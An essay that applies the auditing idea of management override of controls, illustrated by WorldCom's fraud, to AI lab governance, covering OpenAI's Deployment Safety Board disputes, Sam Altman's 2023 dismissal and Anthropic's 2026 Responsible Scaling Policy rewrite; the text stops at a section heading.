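# Management Override of Controls and the Leadership of AI Labs

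## What auditors mean by management override

Management override of controls is the auditing term for senior managers bypassing the procedures that everyone else in an organisation must follow. For example, a finance chief might tell a bookkeeper to record a sale that never happened, or a chief executive might have staff skip an approval to make the company's results look better. Auditors assume this risk exists at every company they examine, including those with good procedures and reputable managers.

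The idea has an obvious use at companies that develop advanced AI, because their executives write the safety policies, decide how those policies apply, and are in a position to set them aside. But auditors developed the term for financial statements, and few writers on AI use it, so anyone who applies it to an AI lab has to justify the comparison case by case.

### Internal control and the gap at the top

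The usual definition of internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines it as a process, run by an organisation's board, managers and other staff, designed to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance.

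Much of internal control is routine. For example, one employee enters a supplier's invoice and another approves the payment, so that neither can pay a fictitious supplier alone. Each month, someone compares the cash balance in the ledger with the bank statement. COSO calls such steps control activities, which are one of its five components of internal control. The others are the control environment (the standards of conduct that the board and senior managers set), risk assessment, information and communication, and monitoring.

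COSO's phrase "reasonable assurance" is deliberately modest because even an effective system can fail through unsuitable objectives, poor judgement, mistakes, collusion, events outside the organisation, or management's ability to override the controls. A clerk's mistake usually spoils one transaction, but COSO warns that "the entire system may fail" where managers can override controls.

Under *AS 2401*, the US auditing standard on fraud, management is responsible for designing controls and keeping them running, which puts managers in a position to get around them. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee the audits of public companies. Managers can also direct employees to take part in a fraud, or ask for their help. A second signature protects a company only if the second signatory feels free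 to refuse, and that person often works for the manager who wants the signature. The habit of ignoring controls can begin with something other than greed. *Management Override*, the Minnesota State Auditor's guidance for public bodies, describes the official who has "too many important things to do" to follow procedure.

Enforcement records give some idea of how often senior executives are involved in accounting fraud. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study commissioned by COSO, covers 347 cases from 1998 to 2007 in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, alleged that a public company had falsified its accounts. The SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89% of them, up from 83% of the 294 cases in the previous study, which covered 1987 to 1997. It named the chief executive in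 72% of cases in both periods, while the share naming the chief financial officer rose from 43% to 65%.

The study covers only alleged frauds that the SEC chose to pursue, and Beasley and colleagues observe that the vast majority of public companies appear to report without material fraud. The 89% therefore does not show how likely a given chief executive is to cheat, and it may be inflated if the SEC prefers cases against senior people. It is not a count of overrides either, since an executive can falsify the accounts of a company that has hardly any controls to override. The study also found that the boards of companies accused of fraud differed little from those of similar companies with no alleged fraud, and some of the differences were the opposite of what one might expect, which is a problem for anyone hoping to spot the danger from outside.

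### From SAS 99 to AS 2401

The modern American rule dates from October 2002, when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which later called override the "Achilles' heel" of fraud prevention, issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99, or SAS 99. According to O'Reilly's *SAS 99*, the standard was partly a response to the scandals at Enron, WorldCom, Adelphia and Tyco, in which senior executives had manipulated the accounts and outside auditors had failed to uncover it.

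The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditors’ Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2003) explained the new requirements to practitioners. Audit teams had to discuss how the client might commit fraud and hide it. They had to question staff outside the accounts department, because people who knew of past frauds had often said afterwards that they would have told someone, "but nobody asked". They also had to vary their tests from year to year so that managers could not learn which areas auditors never checked.

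SAS 99 required auditors to always identify management override as a fraud risk. Auditors ordinarily assess a risk and then decide how much testing it needs. But override takes unpredictable forms, which makes it hard to design a procedure to assess the risk in advance, so SAS 99 required auditors to test for override at every client.

SAS 99 became part of the PCAOB's rulebook after the board adopted a set of existing standards in April 2003 (PCAOB, *Pre-Reorganized Auditing Standards and Interpretations*). It became AS 2401 in a reorganisation that took effect on 31 December 2016, according to the PCAOB's *Standards Reorganization Go Live* (2017). Its substance has barely changed. In the first version of the key paragraph, still available on the PCAOB's website, the override tests were in addition to the auditor's other responses to fraud risk. An amendment made them part of those responses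 for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2010. Both versions describe managers overriding "established controls that otherwise appear to be operating effectively". The international standard, ISA 240 (Revised), which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, likewise treats override as a fraud risk at every company.

AS 2401 also contains a short account of why people commit fraud. Three conditions are generally present, in the PCAOB's view, and accountants know them as the fraud triangle:

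- **Pressure:** managers or employees have an incentive, or someone is leaning on them.
- **Opportunity:** controls are missing or weak, or management can override them.
- **Rationalisation:** those involved can justify the act to themselves.

Override is a kind of opportunity, and the hardest kind for a company to remove. The company can add a missing control or repair a weak one, but somebody will still have authority over the people who operate it.

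The PCAOB says that some people have a character that lets them knowingly act dishonestly, but that "even otherwise honest individuals can commit fraud" if their surroundings put enough pressure on them. The greater the pressure, the more easily they can rationalise the act. Managers may tell themselves that a misstatement is only an aggressive reading of complicated rules, or that it is temporary and better results will correct it. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors therefore may not rely on a belief in managers' integrity, even after years of good experience with them. They should keep a questioning mind and not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest.

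### The three required tests

An auditor who tests a control looks for signs that it worked, such as a signature on a form or a completed reconciliation. An override can leave those signs in place, because a manager can tell somebody to sign. The PCAOB warns that colluding employees may even give the auditor false evidence that a control has been operating. AS 2401 therefore requires three procedures that examine the accounts themselves rather than the controls. The auditor uses them to look for material misstatements, meaning errors or omissions large enough to matter to the people who rely on the accounts.

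A journal entry moves an amount from one account to another in a company's ledger. Routine entries, such as monthly sales, generally pass through the ordinary controls, but entries for one-off events may not. Staff also make some adjustments directly in a draft of the financial statements, without recording them in the ledger. A manager with authority over the accounts can change a result most easily through these one-off entries and adjustments.

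The auditor first learns who can make entries and who must approve them, then selects particular entries and examines the support for them, and also asks the people involved whether they have seen anything unusual. The PCAOB describes what to look for:

- entries to accounts that the company seldom uses
- entries by people who do not normally make them
- entries at or after the end of the period with little or no explanation
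- round numbers, or amounts with a consistent ending number

Auditors concentrate their testing of journal entries on the end of the reporting period, when fraudulent entries are most common, but they must consider the rest of the year too. Good controls over journal entries may reduce the amount of testing, but the auditor must still select specific entries and check them.

In *Audit Focus*, a PCAOB publication that guides auditors of smaller public companies, the board's staff report that they continue to find many deficiencies in journal-entry testing. Some auditors did not check whether the company had given them a complete list of entries. Others set criteria for suspicious entries and then tested none of the entries that met them.

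Accounts depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, how long a machine will last, or what a lawsuit will cost. A biased estimate breaks no visible rule, so the auditor must compare the previous year's significant estimates with what actually happened. Suppose a company expected $10 million of its customers' debts to go bad and $14 million did. One miss means little. But if the estimate falls short every year, by roughly the amount the company needed to reach its profit forecast, the auditor has found a bias that checking the estimate's paperwork would not have revealed. The auditor then has to consider whether the circumstances behind the bias amount to a risk of fraud. The PCAOB adds that this review is not meant to question the auditor's own earlier judgements, which were based on what people knew at the time.

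**Unusual transactions.** The last procedure covers significant deals outside the normal course of business, or deals that look odd in their timing, size or nature. The auditor reads the documents, checks whether the company authorised the deal under its own policies, and asks what business purpose it served. Warning signs include a needlessly complex structure, a counterparty that could not pay without the company's help, a deal made just before the end of the period and unwound just after, and a management that puts more weight on the accounting treatment than on the economic substance. The auditor must also evaluate whether the accounts disclose the deal properly. This procedure can catch manipulation even when the paperwork is in order, such as a properly authorised sale to a friendly company made only to raise the year's revenue.

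### Override and intervention

COSO defines "management override" as "overruling prescribed policies or procedures for illegitimate purposes", meaning for personal gain or to make the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. Managers sometimes have good reason to depart from procedure, and the definition excludes those cases. COSO's examples of illegitimate purposes include meeting a target that bonuses depend on, raising a company's market value before a public offering, and hiding a failure to comply with the law.

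COSO calls a departure from a control "management intervention" when it has a legitimate purpose. COSO considers intervention necessary because nobody can design a process that anticipates every risk. For example, if a flood cuts off the office where the second signatory works, a finance director might approve the payroll alone, write down the reason and tell the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts). Managers generally intervene openly, either under a policy or with the knowledge of the appropriate people. Overrides usually go unrecorded, and the manager intends to cover them up.

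COSO does not turn the distinction into a test, but four questions follow from it, and they suit a decision about an AI model as well as one about a ledger:

1. Did someone depart from a prescribed control?
2. Was that person able to direct others?
3. Was the departure on the record or hidden?
4. What was its purpose?

Override requires a departure from a prescribed control, so an executive who changes a rule through the proper procedure has not overridden it, even if the new rule is worse. Override differs from intervention in its purpose, which is the hardest element to establish because people rarely write down a bad motive. Concealment is evidence of a bad motive but not proof of one, since a manager may hide a defensible decision out of embarrassment or do something indefensible openly. COSO itself says only that interventions are "generally" overt and that overrides "usually" go undocumented.

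### WorldCom's line costs

The American telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, and investigators then reconstructed an override almost entry by entry. A special committee of directors who had joined the board after the fraud found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002 (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*). Most of that sum involved line costs, the cost of carrying a call or data from one end to the other, which made up about half of the company's expenses.

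Analysts watched the ratio of line costs to revenue. Throughout 2001 WorldCom reported it at about 42%, though the true figure was usually above 50%. In 1999 and 2000 the company had held its reported costs down by improperly releasing about $3.3 billion of accruals, which are sums set aside for bills still to come. By the end of 2000 it had few large accruals left. On 17 April 2001 operating managers concluded that they could cut no further, with the ratio still at roughly 50%, but when WorldCom announced its first-quarter results on 26 April, it reported 42%.

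The difference came largely from reclassifying costs. A company deducts an operating expense from profit at once, but spreads the cost of an asset, such as a cable, over the years it uses the asset. WorldCom moved $544 million of line costs into its asset accounts for that quarter and made similar transfers in each of the next four, for a total of about $3.5 billion. In three of the five quarters, the transfer turned a loss into a profit.

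| Quarter | Line costs moved to assets | Pre-tax result reported | Result without the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2001 | $560 million | $159 million profit | $401 million loss |
| Fourth quarter 2001 | $841 million | $401 million profit | $440 million loss |
| First quarter 2002 | $818 million | $240 million profit | $578 million loss |

Beresford and colleagues attribute the decision to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, with the involvement or at least the cooperation of David Myers, the controller, and Buford Yates, the director of general accounting. They could not interview any of the three, or the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. Sullivan told a director that Ebbers had known of the transfers, but the investigators had no direct evidence of it. Myers and Yates pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2002 and Sullivan in 2004, and a jury convicted Ebbers in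 2005. A manager in Myers and Yates's department had already proposed something similar to the transfers in July 2000, and Yates answered that he and Myers could find no support for it in the accounting rules.

WorldCom did have controls against this. Its accounting policy prohibited treating operating line costs as assets, and it ordinarily required an Authorization for Expenditure to approve and track capital spending. The transfers bypassed that process because the General Accounting group made them directly in the general ledger as corporate adjustments. In April 2001 a director in the group gave a manager one page of amounts and account numbers, and the manager booked a $771 million reduction in line costs on that basis. She had no concerns at the time and often booked entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support. For the third quarter, Myers gave the head of capital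 reporting the figure on a Post-it note.

Other departments then had to adjust their records by hand to match, and people there noticed. By early 2002 several had refused to take part, and someone else made the entry instead. Members of the property accounting group told the investigators that they had nowhere to complain, because their superiors were requesting or making the entries and they understood that internal audit, the company's team for checking its controls, reported to Sullivan.

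The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, relied heavily on WorldCom's controls instead of testing records in the traditional way. WorldCom staff repeatedly refused Andersen's requests for access to the computerised general ledger. In August 2001, after Andersen had expressed interest in the account that held the transfers, the head of property accounting moved the first quarter's $544 million out of it and recorded it as ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Many of the entries were round, late and unexplained, all characteristics that AS 2401 now requires auditors to look for. SAS 99 was not yet in force. If it had been, a journal-entry test would have had a good chance of finding the entries, provided the auditor insisted on seeing the journal.

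Internal audit came close to finding the transfers in 2001. In December it received a chart that listed $2.3 billion of capital spending, about a third of the company's total, under "Corporate", and an audit manager asked what the projects were. The final version of the chart left out most of that amount, with a footnote. The team focused on operations at the time, and one employee said it also wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

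In May 2002, soon after Ebbers resigned, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, started a follow-up audit earlier than planned and widened it to include accounting questions. Accounts differ on why. On 29 May, a manager explaining a mismatch between two reports mentioned "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had apparently never heard. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the work until the third quarter, but she carried on. Her colleague Gene Morse gained access to the journal-entry system and quickly found the first of the entries, which stood out because their amounts were so large and round.

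WorldCom's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act*, which it gave to the SEC that June, describes what happened next. Around 12 June, Cooper and another colleague took the matter to the chairman of the board's audit committee. Around 17 June, they questioned Myers, who, by the investigators' account, said he had no support for the entries and was not going to create any. On 25 June, the board dismissed Sullivan, and WorldCom announced that it would restate its accounts by $3.852 billion, a figure that also included some smaller line-cost adjustments.

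Two of the four questions are easy to answer. The transfers broke company policy and bypassed the authorisation process, and the people behind them could direct the staff who made the entries. Whether the departure was on the record is harder to judge. The transfers were recorded in the ledger under a separate name, and employees in at least three departments knew about them. The board and the public did not know, and both Sullivan and Myers said that Andersen had not known either. COSO expects managers to disclose an intervention to the appropriate people, and an entry visible mainly to their own subordinates falls well short of that.

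Sullivan defended the transfers to the board in a two-page paper. He argued that WorldCom had leased network capacity ahead of demand and should not have to recognise the expense until the capacity brought in revenue. Beresford and colleagues replied that the amounts far exceeded the unused capacity the company's own managers had identified, and that they had found no documents to support the entries. They wrote that the only consistent result of the transfers was a ratio of 42%.

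## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board and the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB), at first a joint body with Microsoft, reviewed models before release, a control much like requiring a second signature on a payment. Journalists and former insiders have described three incidents from 2022 and 2023 in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly gave a false account of an approval or an exemption, or did not mention that a partner had skipped a review. OpenAI's board of directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, so the case also bears on whether a board can enforce controls against a chief executive.

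Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, but Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and his lawyers had a strong incentive to draw out testimony that made Altman look untrustworthy. The other main accounts are a book by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, which the newspaper excerpted in March 2025, and a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz from April 2026.

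### What the DSB reviewed

DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt, describes the DSB as OpenAI's "joint safety committee with Microsoft". AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* compares the DSB's work to a final inspection before a product ships.

The limits of the DSB's authority are less clear, and the disputes are the best evidence of them. New features for an existing model needed the DSB's approval, and so did a test that Microsoft ran with an early model in India. The third incident was a dispute over whether every new version of a model needed approval. This uncertainty matters because the first of the four questions drawn from COSO's definition of override is whether anyone departed from a prescribed control. OpenAI had no published safety policy that outsiders could check until its Preparedness Framework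 came out in December 2023, after all three incidents.

### The GPT-4 enhancements

According to Hagey, Altman told the board of directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the DSB had approved only one.

It is unclear whether OpenAI released the other two before they had approval. If it waited, nobody bypassed the DSB, and the failure was in what Altman told the directors. That would still be serious, because directors cannot attend every review and depend on managers to tell them whether the reviews took place. Here, the manager reporting the result led the company that wanted to ship the product. Altman had the authority to direct others, but his purpose is unknown. He may have misunderstood the status of the three approvals rather than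 lied about it.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the board "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" on multiple occasions (Fortune, 2024). She also said that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman maintained that he did not benefit from the fund. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

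### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4, which Farrow and Marantz call an early version of ChatGPT, in India without the DSB's approval. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account of how one director, Tasha McCauley, found out. As she was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the review "just was kind of completely ignored".

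This time Microsoft clearly bypassed a required review. The case differs from typical override, in which a manager pressures a subordinate, because Microsoft's staff did not work for Altman. Mowshowitz, a blogger openly critical of Altman, wrote in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. The New Yorker passage he quotes a year later supports only the charge that Altman failed to report it. Unless Altman approved the test, Microsoft was responsible for the breach, and Altman for not disclosing it.

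The silence matters apart from the breach itself. COSO expects managers to disclose their own interventions, and the same standard should apply when a manager learns that a partner has skipped a review. If Altman knew of the test when he briefed the board, as Farrow and Marantz imply, he left out something that directors overseeing a joint safety body would want to know. Employees evidently knew of the breach, but as at WorldCom, that did not mean that the board knew.

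Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety, has said that the model used in the India test posed no major risk. Her view carries some weight because she was hardly a friendly witness for OpenAI. Musk's legal team called her to testify, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Mowshowitz considers it plausible, but not proven, that the test did lasting harm, because text about the chatbot's behaviour, under its code name Sydney, entered the data used to train later models. Even if Campbell is right, Microsoft ran the test before the body responsible for judging the risk had done so.

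### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The best-documented incident involves Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer. In a video deposition shown to jurors in May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". According to AI Directory, she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his version did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the DSB.

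Press reports of her testimony, including Futurism's *Under Oath*, refer only to "a new AI model". It was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting describes the same episode, including the false claim about the legal department, and names GPT-4 Turbo. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also identifies the model as Turbo. It records the testimony that OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist gave in the same lawsuit on 1 October 2025. A lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever about a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" in a memo he had written, and referred to the episode as "the Turbo matter".

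These accounts are less independent than they look. Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that section came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said he had thought he knew at the time but had relied on "secondhand knowledge". The case therefore depends mainly on Murati, who had at least spoken to both Altman and Kwon and testified under oath.

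If Murati's account is right, the control worked. Altman had authority over her, and if she had accepted his statement, there would have been no review. But she was senior enough to ask Kwon directly and then insist on the review. WorldCom's property accountants were not senior enough to do either. Asking the lawyers was also a simple and obvious way to check a claim that they had agreed to an exemption.

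Whether this was an attempted override depends on what Altman believed. If he knew that Kwon had given no such advice, he tried to bypass a control by inventing a legal opinion, which comes close to COSO's definition. If he had misunderstood a conversation with Kwon, he made a mistake that Murati caught. Mowshowitz, who considers the alleged lie "highly unacceptable", says skipping the review would not in itself have been a crazy decision. It might have counted as a legitimate intervention if Altman had proposed it openly and recorded his reasons.

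### Sutskever's memos

In the autumn of 2023, the three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) asked Sutskever to put his complaints in writing. Sutskever, also a director, had by his own account been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", and a second memo critical of Brockman. He sent both to the independent directors as disappearing emails because he feared a leak. He did not send Altman the first memo because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

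Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo named other people the directors might want to question, but Sutskever had not interviewed them himself because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He testified that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, though nothing he had learned had changed his view of Altman. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little to gain from damaging it.

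Farrow and Marantz reviewed the memos and notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. They found no single conclusive piece of evidence in either. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". An auditor looking for bias in a company's estimates has a similar difficulty, but can compare the estimates with what later happened. Many of Sutskever's examples concerned conversations, so to check them the board would have had to question the people who took part.

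### The dismissal and its reversal

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They wrote in a statement the next day that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). Brockman, whom they had removed from the board, quit in protest.

The directors gave little further explanation, even to the executives they needed to run the company. Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain why they had fired Altman or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Mowshowitz reads Hagey's account as showing that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, whose complaints had supplied much of their case, but did not tell even her why they had acted. By Sunday, two days after the announcement, she and several colleagues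 were pressing the directors to reinstate Altman and resign, according to press reports collected by Fortune (2023).

Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. He recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed. He also testified that the directors held brief talks with Anthropic about a merger, which he opposed, and that the talks ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

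Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* attributes Altman's return to the staff revolt and to pressure from powerful backers, including Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. Microsoft was also OpenAI's partner in the DSB and had run the India test, so it was poorly placed to defend a board trying to enforce safety reviews. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

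Murati had not changed her mind about Altman's conduct. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports her testimony that he told different people different things and undermined her in her job, but that she backed his return because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange from those days, shown to jurors, in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Her position was coherent because enforcing a control in the Turbo matter meant an awkward conversation and perhaps a delay, while enforcing the board's decision in November meant accepting the possible loss of the company.

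The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they also needed staff and investors to keep working with his replacement. WorldCom's board had an easier task in 2002, because the company's internal auditors had found the improper accounting entries before the board dismissed Scott Sullivan. OpenAI's directors had a file that came mostly from one executive, and they had not asked Altman to respond to it. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

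### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned, the new board formed a committee of Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review what had happened. WilmerHale's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which gave something to each side:

- The old board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons.
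- The board acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".
- The directors acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.
- The cause was a loss of trust, and the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

Altman's defenders cite the last of WilmerHale's findings most often, but it is compatible with Toner's complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes. A director can believe that a model is safe and still lose trust in a chief executive who gives a false account of its safety review. The summary does not mention the DSB. Readers cannot tell from it whether the lawyers looked into the three incidents or, if they did, what they made of Altman's explanations.

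Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI never published the full report. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the lack of disclosure shocked many current and former employees. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors also told the reporters that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary. But Sutskever, who had more reason than most to be suspicious, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

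However good the legal work was, the review's timing was a weakness, because OpenAI had already rehired Altman and the committee was in effect deciding whether to confirm that decision. After hearing WilmerHale's findings, the committee confirmed it, and Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes a joint statement in which Toner and McCauley wished the new board well but added that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

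### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

When Altman testified in May 2026, Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility in cross-examination, citing what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said. Altman told the jury that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, first through a controlling stake or a merger with his car company Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children. This testimony concerns Musk's motives for suing and does not address Murati's account of the DSB. A month earlier, Altman had responded to the New Yorker investigation in a blog post. He acknowledged mistakes in the post, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute with the board, according to AI Directory's *Report questions Sam Altman leadership*.

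Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

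The jury did not decide the merits of Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the court made no finding on whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors. It might not have made one even if Musk had sued in time, because his claims concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, not its safety reviews. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

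## Safety policies that leadership rewrote or reinterpreted, 2025–2026

The disputes over OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board were about whether someone had bypassed a review, but executives who can change a rule or decide what it means may never need to bypass it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. That month OpenAI released a model without some safeguards that a watchdog group believed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

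### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic first published its RSP in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the policy as the first of its kind and count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones.

The policy consisted largely of if-then rules. If a model reached a "capability threshold", such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

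Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It also set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.
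2. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the weakness was in security, it would delete the weights.
3. If a model still in training proved as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so by 2026 these steps were unlikely to stop anything. The promise mattered more for the next level, ASL-4. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would need at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic had left ASL-4 largely undefined, but it had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

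The promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not list the widening in its October 2024 changelog.

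Version 2.2 also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month Anthropic first applied it. The company removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that they had little effect on the risk. Auditors would find that exclusion uncomfortable, because controls are weakest against insiders with broad access.

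### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide measures] unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | No general promise to pause, and a promise to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
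| Security against state-level attackers | Required at the top threshold for automated AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Decision on a model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board before going ahead | The same two people, who inform the board promptly after approving a report on the risks |
| Argument that competitors are as risky | Possible ground for lowering safeguards | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if it plays a major role |
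| Changes to the policy | Proposed by the same two people and approved by the board | No change |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists what the company calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". A new Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it has gone ahead with them.

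The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic had such a model and a clear lead, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it believed it had lost the lead. If all its relevant competitors could already make that argument, it would wait until it could too. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either scenario applies. Whether it delays therefore depends on its own estimate of what its rivals are doing, and it would benefit commercially from an estimate that allowed it to continue.

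On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold at which a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Under version 2.2, crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a formal case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. However, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had separately promised to write sabotage risk reports for clearly more capable models, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. It was therefore already doing some similar work, which makes it less likely that it changed the policy to avoid that work.

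### Who had to agree

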